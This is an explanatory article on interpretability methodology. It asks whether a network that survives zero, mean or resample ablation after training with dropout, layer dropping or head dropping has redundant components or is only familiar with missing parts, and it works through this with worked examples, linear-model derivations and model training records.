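# Does robustness to ablation show redundancy when a network was trained with dropout or layer dropping?

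## Dropout, layer dropping and ablation: the terms and the question

Ablation tests what a part of a neural network contributes. A researcher takes a trained network, replaces the output of one part with some other value, and measures how much worse the network performs. Dropout is a training method that sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero on every training pass, so the network has to learn despite the missing values. Because ablation and dropout disturb a network in much the same way, ablation results are hard to interpret when the network was trained with dropout. Such a network may well still work when a researcher removes one part. This could be because several of its parts hold the same information, or only because training adapted it to missing parts.

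### Layers, attention heads and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A unit is the part of a layer that produces one activation.

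In the simplest design, each layer replaces the list it receives. In a residual network, a layer that receives the list y adds its own result, f(y), and passes on y + f(y). Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also work this way. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one list of numbers for each token through all its layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) writes a layer's output as z + a + m, where z is the incoming list, a is the output of the layer's attention part, and m is the output of its MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads side by side. Each head gives weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current one.

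The running sum is the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel that every head and every MLP reads from and adds its output to, so any component can influence any later one. Removing a component takes one term out of the sum, but later components can still read what all the other earlier ones have written. This makes it at least possible for one component to stand in for another.

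### Dropout and layer dropping

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Each time they presented a training example, they randomly left out each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) with probability 0.5, so that a unit "cannot rely on other hidden units being present". They wanted to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only when several particular others are present. Because any subset of the N hidden units can be left out, dropout training samples from 2^N possible networks that all share the same weights.

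Zeroing units lowers the total signal that reaches the next layer, so dropout needs a correction. Hinton and colleagues halved each unit's outgoing weights at test time, when twice as many units are active as in training. Current software makes the correction during training instead. PyTorch's *Dropout*, a documentation page for a widely used programming library, states that the layer zeroes each element with probability p, independently on every pass, and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p). At evaluation it changes nothing. If a unit's output is 8 and p is 0.2, the next layer receives 0 on a fifth of the passes and 8/0.8 = 10 on the rest, so the average is still 8. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls this version inverted dropout and reports a check in which an implementation with p = 0.3 zeroed 30.0% of the activations in training and changed none at evaluation.

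Layer dropping applies the same idea to whole layers. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, introduced one version for residual image networks. A block of layers in such a network takes an input y and outputs y + f(y). At each training step they randomly set a number b to 1 or 0 for each block and computed y + b·f(y) instead, so a block with b = 0 passed its input on unchanged. They dropped early blocks rarely and the last block half the time, so in a network of 54 blocks, about 40 were active on average. At test time every block runs, with f(y) multiplied by the share of training steps in which that block was active.

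Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, applied layer dropping to transformers, called it LayerDrop, and used a drop rate of 0.2 in their experiments. Huang and colleagues wanted to train very deep networks faster and better, whereas Fan and colleagues wanted a network from which engineers could later remove layers permanently to save computation. Training noise is a general name for dropout, layer dropping and similar random disturbances.

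### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A researcher ablates a component by replacing its output, and three replacements are common. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on another input chosen at random.

A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a unit outputs 2, 3, 9 and 10 on four reference inputs, A, B, C and D, with a mean of 6. The next layer subtracts 6 from the value it receives and outputs "yes" if the result is positive and "no" if it is negative. Without ablation, the results are −4, −3, 3 and 4, so the layer outputs "no" for A and B and "yes" for C and D. Now the researcher runs the network on C and ablates the unit.

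| Ablation | Value in place of 9 | Result after subtracting 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Mean | 6 | 0 |
| Resample | 2, 3 or 10, with equal probability | −4, −3 or 4 |

All three replacements remove the link between the unit's value and the input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call any such method a total ablation. They distinguish two kinds of damage it can do, deletion (the loss of information that later layers needed) and spoofing (the insertion of wrong information). Zero ablation in the example does both, because the next layer loses the information that the input is C and also receives a −6, a stronger "no" than any of the four inputs produces. Mean ablation gives 0, which is between the two answers. Resampling gives "no" in two of three draws and "yes" in the other, so a single draw is unreliable. McGrath and colleagues,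 who used 15 alternative prompts for each resample ablation, point out that mean ablation averages the activations, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different replacements.

Zero ablation of a whole layer in a residual network sets f(y) to zero, so the layer outputs y instead of y + f(y). Layer dropping does exactly this to a layer during training.

### Inside and outside the activations of training

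Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on the activations that its training inputs produce, but it does not shape the network's behaviour on other activations. An ablation can therefore hurt performance just by producing activations outside that range. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) argues that fixing a unit's activation at a value that is highly unlikely for that unit would probably damage performance drastically, whatever the unit's role.

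Zero is the most obviously questionable replacement value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call it "an arbitrary value" in *Interpretability in the Wild* and note that later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant, which zero ablation removes along with the rest of the output. Mean ablation keeps that constant, but the mean may itself be a value that never occurs, like the 6 in the example. Resampling uses values that do occur, but they may never occur together with the network's other activations, because the replaced component now carries information about one input while its neighbours carry information about another.

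Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this last point geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural pairs of activations for two units fill a circle of radius r around the origin, (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first value of (r, 0) with the second value of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 times r from the centre and so outside the circle. Enough recombinations of this kind will produce a point outside nearly any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. Leaving the natural range need not matter, because the next layer's output stays the same if its weights map the change to zero. The troublesome cases are those in which the unnatural activations trigger pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

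Training noise changes which ablations are out of distribution for a network. If the unit in the example had dropout with p = 0.2, the next layer received a zero from it on a fifth of all training passes, and training adjusted that layer's weights on those passes too. A zero from that unit is then in-distribution, meaning that this kind of disturbance occurred often enough in training to shape the network. McGrath and colleagues make the corresponding point about layer dropping, that zero ablation usually takes a network out of distribution unless it was trained with some version of layer dropping. Neither dropout nor layer dropping ever replaces a unit's value with its mean or its value on another input, so they prepare a network only for zero ablation. How well they prepare it depends on which parts the noise removed and how many at a time.

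### The inference in question

A network trained with dropout or layer dropping can learn to perform tolerably with a component's job left undone. This casts doubt on a common conclusion, that if ablating a component does little harm, something else in the network does the same job. That conclusion takes the network's good performance as evidence that the job is still getting done.

Redundancy means that other components carry the same information or do the same computation. In the example, a second unit would also distinguish C and D from A and B, and the next layer could use it when the first unit is ablated. Familiarity means that the network learned during training to cope with that particular disturbance. Suppose there is no second unit, but the correct answer is "yes" for nine inputs in ten. A network with enough layers after the unit could learn to answer "yes" whenever the unit's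 output is exactly zero. Zero ablation would then lower its accuracy by at most ten percentage points, even though the information that separates the two kinds of input would be gone.

The two explanations can both be true of the same network, since noise may be the cause of the redundancy. If any unit can be dropped during training, keeping a second copy of what it carries is one good way to limit the damage. Fan and colleagues describe their method in both terms, saying that it makes a network "robust to subsequent pruning" and that it drops weights in groups "to induce group redundancy". Wang and colleagues found that when they removed some attention heads from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, other heads took over, and they conjectured that dropout had trained the network to withstand faulty parts. Redundancy can also come before dropout. *Introduction to Computer Vision*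 adds a hidden layer of 64 units to a small network and applies dropout there, on the ground that dropout needs some redundancy to work with, though its test case is a toy one with only 12 training images. A history of dropout therefore doesn't refute redundancy, but it does make survival under zero ablation weak evidence for it, so other evidence is needed.

Training with dropout or layer dropping arguably makes zero ablation a better measure of how much performance depends on a component. Zeros no longer do damage just by being unfamiliar, so any remaining damage should reflect what the network loses without the component. But small damage doesn't show that another component does the same work, because training with noise favors any means of keeping the damage small, including a good fallback answer.

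The component may also have been unused on the test inputs, which would explain the result without familiarity or redundancy. A head that copies names does nothing in a text without names, so removing it there will not affect performance, whatever the rest of the network contains. Redundancy also depends on the inputs, since two heads may do the same work on one kind of sentence and different work on others. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts. They think it more likely that parts look redundant when a researcher studies only one of the many tasks a network performs.

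The replacement may also have been close to the real value. If resample ablation happens to put a 10 in place of C's 9, the answer is still "yes". Zero ablation changes nothing if the unit's output was already zero. The danger is more systematic with mean and resample ablation. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, both remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, John hands a drink to somebody, and the network has to supply the name "Mary". One name occurs twice in all their test sentences, and the network uses this repetition to find the answer. A mean over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so they took their averages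 from sentences with three unrelated names instead. If they had used the original sentences, some heads could have seemed dispensable only because the ablation had left their contribution in place.

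## Which ablations training noise actually includes

Training with dropout makes a zero ablation in-distribution only if dropout and the ablation disturb the network in much the same way, and often they don't. They can differ in what they remove (an activation, an attention head or a layer), how many they remove at once, whether they act at one token or at all of them, whether they rescale what remains, and what value they substitute for what they removed.

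Which ablations dropout includes in a transformer depends on where it acts. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists three places: the embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each token), the attention weights, and the output of each attention part or MLP just before it joins the residual stream. Dropout in these places never removes a unit inside an MLP, because such a unit can affect every number in the MLP's output and dropout zeroes only some of them. Output dropout doesn't remove attention heads either, because it acts after the layer has added the heads' outputs together. It would erase an attention part's whole output at one token only if it zeroed every number in that output. With 768 numbers and a dropout rate of p = 0.1, the chance of this is 10^-768.

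Other methods deliberately remove larger pieces. *Explicit Dropout* (2026) classes LayerDrop and head dropout, which randomly removes whole attention heads, as structured variants of dropout. *Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) introduced a form of head dropout. These kinds of noise compare with some typical ablations on the five counts as follows.

| Disturbance | What it removes | How many at once | Where | What remains | Value put in |
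|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout on a layer's output, p = 0.1 | Single activations | About 77 of 768 | Separate draw at each token | Multiplied by 1/0.9 | Zero |
| Attention dropout, p = 0.1 | A head's links to single tokens | About a tenth of the links | Separate draw at each reading token | Multiplied by 1/0.9 | Zero |
| DropHead, rate 0.2 | Whole heads | About 3 of 16 in a layer | All tokens | Multiplied by 16/(heads kept) | Zero |
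| Stochastic depth | Whole blocks | About 14 of 54 | The whole image | Full strength in training, reduced at test time | Zero |
| Zero ablation of a unit | One activation | One | Usually all tokens | Unchanged | Zero |
| Mean ablation by Wang and colleagues | Heads | One or several | Chosen tokens | Unchanged | Average |
| Resample ablation by McGrath and colleagues | An attention part or MLP | One | Last token | Unchanged | Value from another prompt |

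### Removing one activation or many

GPT-2 small carries 768 numbers for each token, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page. If dropout zeroes each number with probability 0.1, a layer's output loses an average of 76.8 numbers per token. The standard deviation is √(768 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 8.3, so the count nearly always lies between 52 and 102. The chance of losing exactly one is 768 × 0.1 × 0.9^767, or about 6 × 10^-34, so in practice dropout never removes just one number, as a single-unit ablation does.

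The rarity of an ablation's exact pattern in training is a poor reason to call it unfamiliar, because training almost never includes the intact network either. The chance that dropout removes none of the 768 numbers is 0.9^768, about 7 × 10^-36. It is better to compare the sizes of the disturbances. Suppose a later component adds up the 768 numbers and each contributes 1. In training, each number that survives dropout is scaled up to 1/0.9 = 1.11, and the sum varies around 768 with a standard deviation of about 9.2. Ablating one unit lowers the sum by 1, which is far less than dropout's usual effect. Even if one unit matters much more than the others, dropout removed it on about a tenth of the training passes, so the later component has had to work without it.

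Rescaling makes little difference when a researcher removes one unit, but a lot when they remove many. Zeroing 77 units without rescaling the rest lowers the sum to 691, more than eight standard deviations below its training average. Multiplying the remaining units by 1.11 would bring it back to about 768. This is an extreme case, since contributions with opposite signs would partly cancel. Still, an ablation can remove the same share of units as dropout and produce activations that training never did.

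### One token or every token

Ordinary dropout zeroes each activation independently at each token. In a sentence of 20 tokens, with a dropout probability of 0.1, a given unit is zeroed at two tokens on average, and at all 20 with probability 10^-20. Training with dropout therefore includes losing a unit at individual tokens, but almost never throughout the sentence, as happens in most unit ablations.

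The difference matters because attention can fetch the missing information from another token. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019) noticed this while designing *DropAttention*, a form of dropout for attention. When they dropped scattered words, the next layer could restore the lost information from the surrounding words, so they also tried dropping runs of adjacent words. Ablating at every token likewise removes a source of information that ordinary dropout nearly always leaves in place.

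Some kinds of dropout act on the whole sequence. Lin and colleagues explain that variational dropout drops the same units at every step of a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time. With p = 0.1, a given unit is missing at all 20 steps with probability 0.1, compared with 10^-20 if units were dropped independently at each step. A reported dropout rate is therefore not enough to tell whether training removed units for whole sequences.

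Some ablations act on only a few tokens. McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output at the last token of the prompt, and Wang and colleagues removed heads at particular positions in a sentence. In this respect, both are closer to dropout than deletion at every token would be. But dropout replaces values with zeros, and neither group did. Zoneout, another method for recurrent networks that Lin and colleagues describe, is probably the closest of these training methods to resampling. It makes a unit keep its value from the previous step instead of going to zero, but that value comes from the same sequence rather than an unrelated input.

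### Attention dropout and focused heads

Attention dropout can remove a head's entire output, but only if the head attends to very few tokens. It applies dropout, with the usual rescaling, to the head's attention weights, which sum to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to the output.

If a head puts all its weight on a single token and dropout is applied to attention weights with p = 0.1, that weight becomes 1/0.9 = 1.11 on 90% of passes and zero on the other 10%. When the weight is zero, the head contributes nothing, exactly as under zero ablation. The draws are independent, so two such heads lose their outputs together on 1% of passes. The network is therefore often trained without one of these heads at a given token, and sometimes without both.

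By contrast, a head that spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens loses ten of its links on average, with a standard deviation of three. That is about a tenth of its weight, which the rescaling restores on average. The head loses all of its links with probability 10^-100. Zero ablation can therefore be in-distribution for a focused head and far out of distribution for a diffuse one, even in the same network with the same dropout rate.

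Most heads will fall between these cases. If a head gives token j the weight a_j, its total weight after dropout has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p) × Σa_j². The sum of squares is 1 for the head that attends to one token and 0.01 for the head that attends to 100 evenly. With p = 0.1, the standard deviation of the total weight is 0.33 for the focused head and 0.033 for the diffuse one. Researchers can calculate this standard deviation from the attention weights on their own test sentences, but they need to do so for each kind of input because the same head may be focused on one sentence and diffuse on another.

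In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, with an average attention weight of 0.59 on that name. If GPT-2's training included attention dropout at 0.1, each head would have lost its link to the name on a tenth of such predictions, and all three would have lost it together on about one in a thousand. This is milder than zero ablation, because each head would still pass on what it read from other tokens with the remaining 0.41 of its weight. In the experiment that revealed the backup heads, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing all three heads' outputs at once with averages. Attention dropout would have caused a similar loss of information, though rarely, and would not have put in averages.

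Attention dropout also acts independently at each reading token. The focused head in the first example would lose its output at all of 20 reading tokens with probability 10^-20, the same as for a single activation. Training therefore almost never includes removing a head throughout a text, even if the head always reads only one token.

How the training code rescales the attention weights can matter just as much. Lin and colleagues divided the surviving weights by their actual sum, because dividing by 1 − p doesn't keep the total at 1. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and dropout with p = 0.1 removes the first weight. Under the usual rule, the second weight becomes 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 and the head's output nearly vanishes. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, it becomes 0.1/0.1 = 1 and the head copies from the second token at full strength. A network trained this way learns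 to handle a head that reads the wrong token, which is closer to resampling than to zero ablation.

Dropping whole heads avoids this dependence on the attention pattern. Zhou and colleagues made one random draw per head and applied it to the head's whole output, so diffuse and focused heads were both removed completely. Their translation experiments used a drop rate of 0.2 in a transformer with 16 heads in each attention layer. Each head was missing on a fifth of the passes, and a layer lost exactly one head on 11% of passes (16 × 0.2 × 0.8^15). When a layer lost one head, they multiplied the outputs of the remaining 15 by 16/15, an increase of about 7% that a standard zero ablation leaves out. Other layers lost heads on the same pass, so removing a single head from the trained network is again milder than what training usually did.

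### Skipping layers

Stochastic depth seems to closely match deleting a layer, since both remove a block's whole contribution. But the two differ considerably in how many blocks they remove and how strongly the remaining blocks run.

Huang and colleagues decreased the probability that a block survives linearly with depth. Block l of L survives with probability 1 − (l/L)(1 − p_L), where p_L is the survival probability of the last block, which they set to 0.5. They reasoned that later blocks build on the simple features that early blocks extract, so early blocks should be dropped less often. In their 54-block network, the first block survives with probability 0.99 and the middle one with probability 0.75. The number of skipped blocks averages 13.75, about a quarter of the network, with a standard deviation of about 3.

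Together, these probabilities give a chance of about one in a million that a pass skips exactly one block. Huang and colleagues drew the blocks to skip once per mini-batch, the group of examples behind a single weight update. Their training on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, went through 45,000 images 500 times in mini-batches of 128, which makes about 176,000 updates. The network therefore probably never ran with just one block missing during training, though it routinely ran with a dozen or more missing. Layer dropping in a shallower network can include single deletions. At Fan and colleagues' drop rate of 0.2, a 12-layer network would lose exactly one layer on 21% of passes.

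Multiplying f(y) by the survival probability p at test time reproduces the average effect of the skips. For a fixed input y, a block outputs y + f(y) in a fraction p of training passes and y in the rest, which averages to y + p·f(y). The last block has p = 0.5, so if y is 10 and f(y) is 4, it outputs 14 or 10 equally often in training and 12 at test time. The match is exact only for a single block with a fixed input, because the blocks after it are nonlinear.

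The scaling makes some deletions much closer to training conditions than others. Deleting the last block at test time changes its output from 12 to 10. The block produced 10 on half of all training passes, and the deletion removes only half of what a skip removed in training. The first block runs at 99% of full strength at test time, so deleting it removes almost everything it added during training. Training skipped this block on only 0.9% of updates, about 1,600 of the 176,000. In a network trained with stochastic depth, zero ablation is therefore well within the training distribution for the last blocks but only marginally within it for the first ones. This difference matters when researchers compare the damage from deleting early and late layers.

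The remaining blocks also run at between 50% and 99% strength in the ablated network, whereas in training each ran at full strength or not at all. The same is true of the intact test network, so the ablation doesn't cause this difference. But to reproduce a training pass exactly, researchers would have to skip a random quarter of the blocks and run the others at full strength.

### What is known about particular models

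Whether any of this applies to a given model depends on how its developers trained it, which is documented better for some models than for others. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives a dropout rate of 0.3 for the original 2017 transformer and 0.1 for GPT-2 and Google's BERT and T5. It also notes that no dropout is reported for recent open models such as Meta's LLaMA. The paper's explanation is that large models are now usually trained on each text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit.

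The available detail on GPT-2's dropout rates comes from Hugging Face's software, not OpenAI's training records. Hugging Face gives default rates of 0.1 for embedding, attention and residual dropout. Hugging Face staff added and edited the model's configuration file between 2019 and 2020, according to its commit history. The defaults are plausible because they match the rate that Liu and colleagues report, but the argument about attention dropout in GPT-2 depends specifically on the attention rate. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* also gives defaults of 0.1 for BERT's hidden activations and attention weights.

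| Model | Training noise | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | Dropout, 0.3 | Summary by Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | Dropout, 0.1, including attention dropout | Overall rate from the same summary, separate rates only from software defaults |
| BERT | Dropout, 0.1, including attention dropout | Overall rate from the same summary, separate rates only from software defaults |
| T5 | Dropout, 0.1 | Summary by Liu and colleagues |
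| LLaMA | None reported | Absence of a report, not a stated rate of zero |
| Chinchilla-type model with 7 billion parameters | No dropout, stochastic depth or layer dropping | Direct statement by McGrath and colleagues |
| BERT-base and Pythia models retrained by Liu and colleagues | Dropout at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on attention and MLP blocks | Settings of a controlled experiment |
| 110-layer residual image network | Stochastic depth, survival falling to 0.5 | Settings reported by Huang and colleagues |

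The Chinchilla-type model from Google DeepMind is the most clearly documented case of a language model trained without noise. Liu and colleagues trained their own copies of two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models made for research, so the dropout rates they used don't describe the released models. An ablation study of the released Pythia models, OPT, GPT-Neo or a vision transformer needs that model's own training configuration, because neither the architecture nor a library's default settings can establish which noise was used in training.

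A single dropout rate can also fail to describe all of training. Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained had dropout only for the first 35% of training, so most of their weight updates took place without it. Other models first get dropout after pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT models, training them further on a specific task, they used dropout even for models pretrained without it. Ablating one of those fine-tuned models would test a network that had some training with dropout, although its pretraining record lists none.

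## What noisy training can teach, and what each ablation would then show

Even when training noise includes a particular ablation, the network learns only what lowers its training loss. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, an exact formula gives dropout's effect on that loss. The formula shows that the loss under dropout is lower when the model uses several copies of the same information. But copies alone don't protect the model when one is removed.

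### What dropout rewards in a linear model

Take a model with inputs x_i, weights w_i and a correct answer y. Its output is w·x, short for Σ w_i x_i, and its squared loss is (y − w·x)². Dropout multiplies each input by a random number m_i, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The average of m_i is 1, so the average output remains w·x. The average of m_i² is (1 − p)/(1 − p)² = 1/(1 − p), which makes the variance of m_i equal to 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p). The draws are independent, so the variances of the terms w_i x_i m_i add up. The expected squared error of a random output is the squared error of its average plus its variance, which gives:

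expected loss = (y − w·x)² + (p/(1 − p)) Σ w_i² x_i²

The second term penalises heavy reliance on any one input because it squares the weights. For inputs of the same size, a single weight of 1 adds twice as much to the penalty as two weights of 0.5 combined.

Suppose the model has two identical inputs, both equal to 1, and the target is 1. Without dropout, any two weights that sum to 1 give a loss of zero, whether they are 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. With p = 0.1, the factor p/(1 − p) is 1/9, and the loss becomes (1 − w_1 − w_2)² + (w_1² + w_2²)/9. For any given sum, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, so both weights should have the same value w. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 2w = w/9, so w = 9/19, and the loss is 1/19, or about 0.053. A model that used only one of the inputs would do best with a weight of 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.1. With k copies the lowest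 possible loss is 1/(9k + 1), so each added copy lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Dropout therefore creates redundancy here, since the best model uses both inputs equally, while a model trained without dropout might ignore one. But zeroing one input of the trained model halves its output, from 18/19 to 9/19. The remaining input still carries all the information, but a linear model can't raise that input's weight to compensate. It can limit the loss only by relying less on each input. With ten copies, for example, losing one would lower the output by a tenth.

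The formula is closely related to ridge regression, a standard method that penalises the sum of squared weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) recovers the known result that adding random noise to the inputs of a linear regression is exactly equivalent to ridge regression. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) averages over the dropout draws and also obtains a least-squares loss with a penalty on squared weights. Part of the result carries over to nonlinear networks. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) derives the same kind of penalty for dropout on the last hidden layer of a deep network, where the output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations.

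Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied linear networks with one hidden layer and dropout on the hidden units. The penalty is p/(1 − p) times the sum, over hidden units, of the squared length of a unit's incoming weights times the squared length of its outgoing weights. They proved that the product of the two lengths is the same for every hidden unit in an optimal network. Many settings of the hidden weights compute the same function, and among these the penalty is lowest when all units have equal influence. With one input, one output, two hidden units, and incoming weights tied to outgoing ones, the best weights are equal in size, so both hidden units carry the same signal.

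However, units can have equal influence without being redundant. A network of the same tied kind that must reproduce two unrelated inputs with two hidden units can give each input its own unit, with equally large weights. This solution meets Mianjy and colleagues' conditions for an optimum. Ablating either unit then removes one input completely, even though training with dropout has made their influence equal. Dropout can create copies only if the network has spare units.

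Classifiers can also survive ablation by making confident predictions. In logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* finds that the penalty from noise also shrinks as predictions move away from ½. Training with noise therefore rewards confident predictions as well as small weights. If the weighted sum is 6, the predicted probability of "yes" is 99.8%. Ablating a unit that contributes 2 leaves a sum of 4 and a probability of 98.2%, so the answer doesn't change. No other unit has made up for the lost contribution, and none need carry the same information. A loss like this can easily leave accuracy unchanged, but it would show up in the weighted sum.

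### How a network can learn to notice a missing input

Unlike a linear network, a nonlinear one can respond differently when an input is missing. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, analysed a very simple task in which this helps. In half of the examples, every input and the correct answer are 0, and in the other half they are all 1, so the inputs are copies of each other. The answer is larger when the inputs are larger, so positive weights would seem to be enough. The hidden units are rectified linear units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and output zero for a negative one.

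Dropout with p = 0.5 makes the number of surviving inputs vary from pass to pass, so the output of a network that added them up would vary too. Helmbold and Long constructed a network that avoids this by using negative weights. Suppose there are two inputs, each equal to 1 when present. One hidden unit outputs x_1 and another outputs max(0, x_2 − x_1). When both inputs are present, the hidden units output 1 and 0. If x_1 is missing, they output 0 and 1, and if x_2 is missing, they output 1 and 0, so the total is 1 in all three cases. With more inputs, each hidden unit subtracts all the earlier inputs from its own, so only the first surviving input contributes to the total.

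If dropout removes both inputs, an example with the answer 1 looks the same as one with the answer 0. Examples with the answer 0 make up half of all training passes, and examples with the answer 1 that lost both inputs make up another eighth (½ × ¼). When the network receives two zeros, the answer is therefore 1 in one fifth of cases, and the best output is 1/5. Helmbold and Long used a constant at the output to give their network this answer. With enough hidden units, its training loss approaches ½ × (1/5)² + ⅛ × (4/5)² = 1/10. They proved that no network with only non-negative weights can get below 1/8, so every optimal network for this task has at least one negative weight. They proved the same for more than 18 inputs.

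This small network combines redundancy with familiarity. Zeroing one input does no harm because the other is a copy and the hidden units switch to it automatically. Zeroing both leaves only a guess, which training has adjusted to do as little harm as possible. This protection is specific to where dropout acted. If a researcher ablates the hidden unit that carries x_1 instead of the input x_1, the other hidden unit stays at zero because x_1 is still subtracted, so the pair contributes nothing. Helmbold and Long's network withstands dropout on its hidden units by having many such pairs.

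The negative weights only cancel variation that dropout introduced and contribute nothing to the task. Helmbold and Long point out that these weights use up capacity the network could have used for real patterns. They also regard the weights as a form of co-adaptation, because the unit that computes x_2 − x_1 is useful only alongside the one that carries x_1. Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to prevent this kind of dependence. A network can therefore survive dropout even when its units depend heavily on each other.

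It is less certain whether ordinary training finds such solutions. Helmbold and Long trained 1,000 pairs of networks with five inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units. The two networks in a pair started from identical weights, and only one was trained with dropout. The dropout network ended with more negative weights in 584 pairs, fewer in 338, and the same number in 78. Helmbold and Long suggest that the starting weights explain some of the 338 opposite cases, since a hidden unit that outputs zero on both examples never changes without dropout. They counted negative weights but didn't check whether these formed the switching arrangement from the proof.

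Li and Janson assume that larger networks learn something similar from dropout, so that later layers treat a zero as a sign that the component carries no information. They also expect dropout training to spread the same computation over many components, which would make each one look less important and the network harder to analyse. Helmbold and Long's construction shows that a network can benefit from detecting a zero, but not how often large networks do so.

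### One signal, one or two copies, three ablations

A small example shows how familiarity and redundancy affect each type of ablation. A signal s has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 and is never zero. For instance, it could be 1 or 3 with equal probability. Either one unit carries s, or two units each carry a complete copy. A downstream unit outputs the value it receives, or the average if there are two copies, so the intact output is always s. The researcher ablates one unit and records the mean squared change in the output. The example ignores the rescaling of surviving units.

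The downstream unit processes a zero like any other value unless training has included zeros, in which case it treats a zero as a missing value and uses the other copy, or the mean of 2 if there is no other copy. Rectified units can implement this. With one copy u between 1 and 3, the output u + 2·max(0, 1 − u) equals u when the copy is present and 2 when it is zeroed. With two copies, the unit can add ½·max(0, u_2 − 3u_1), ½·max(0, u_1 − 3u_2) and 2·max(0, 1 − u_1 − u_2) to their average. All three terms are zero when both values are between 1 and 3. If only u_1 is zero, the first term adds the missing half of u_2. If both values are zero, the last term supplies the mean of 2.

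With one copy and unfamiliar zeros, zero ablation changes the output from s to 0. The mean squared change is the average of s², which is the squared mean plus the variance, 4 + 1 = 5. Mean ablation replaces s with its average, 2, so the output changes by 2 − s and the mean squared change is just the variance, 1. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) draws the same distinction for attention heads, where zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resample ablation replaces s with an independent draw s′, so the mean squared change is the sum of the two draws' variances, 1 + 1 = 2.

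If the downstream unit has learned to handle zeros, it substitutes 2 for the missing value, which reduces the damage from zero ablation from 5 to 1. The other two ablations still cause damage of 1 and 2, because neither replaces the value with zero.

With two copies and unfamiliar zeros, the downstream unit averages the replacement with the intact copy. The output changes half as much as before, so the squared change is a quarter as large: 5/4 = 1.25 for zero ablation, 1/4 = 0.25 for mean ablation and 2/4 = 0.5 for resample ablation. If zeros are also familiar, the downstream unit responds to a zero by using the other copy alone, so the output is still s and the change under zero ablation is 0. Mean and resample ablation still give 0.25 and 0.5 because the unit averages those replacements with the intact copy.

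| Network | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, zeros unfamiliar | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| One copy, zeros familiar | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two copies, zeros unfamiliar | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Two copies, zeros familiar | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A network that withstands zero ablation only because it was trained with zeros should still lose performance under mean and resample ablation. If the network is redundant, with a second copy of what was ablated, it should lose less performance under all three.

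Resampling does exactly twice the harm of mean ablation in every row. This holds for any downstream computation that is linear in the replaced value. If the output changes by c per unit change in that value, the mean squared change is c² times the value's variance under mean ablation and 2c² times the variance under resampling. A researcher who compares the two methods should therefore expect resampling to look worse even if nothing else is wrong. The factor of two depends on squaring each change before averaging. If researchers first average the effects of many replacements for each input, as McGrath and colleagues do, the difference disappears in the linear case, because the average of s′ − s over all draws of s′ is 2 − s, the same as the effect of mean ablation.

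A small number in the table is not by itself a sign of redundancy. A unit with no copy would produce 1.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the same as two copies with unfamiliar zeros, if its value entered the output with a weight of one half. Ablating several units together helps to separate the cases. Mean ablation of both copies gives 1, twice the sum of the two separate results (0.25 + 0.25), while for two units carrying unrelated signals it would give 0.5, equal to the sum. The contrast is greater with two copies and familiar zeros, since zeroing either unit alone has no effect but zeroing both gives 1.

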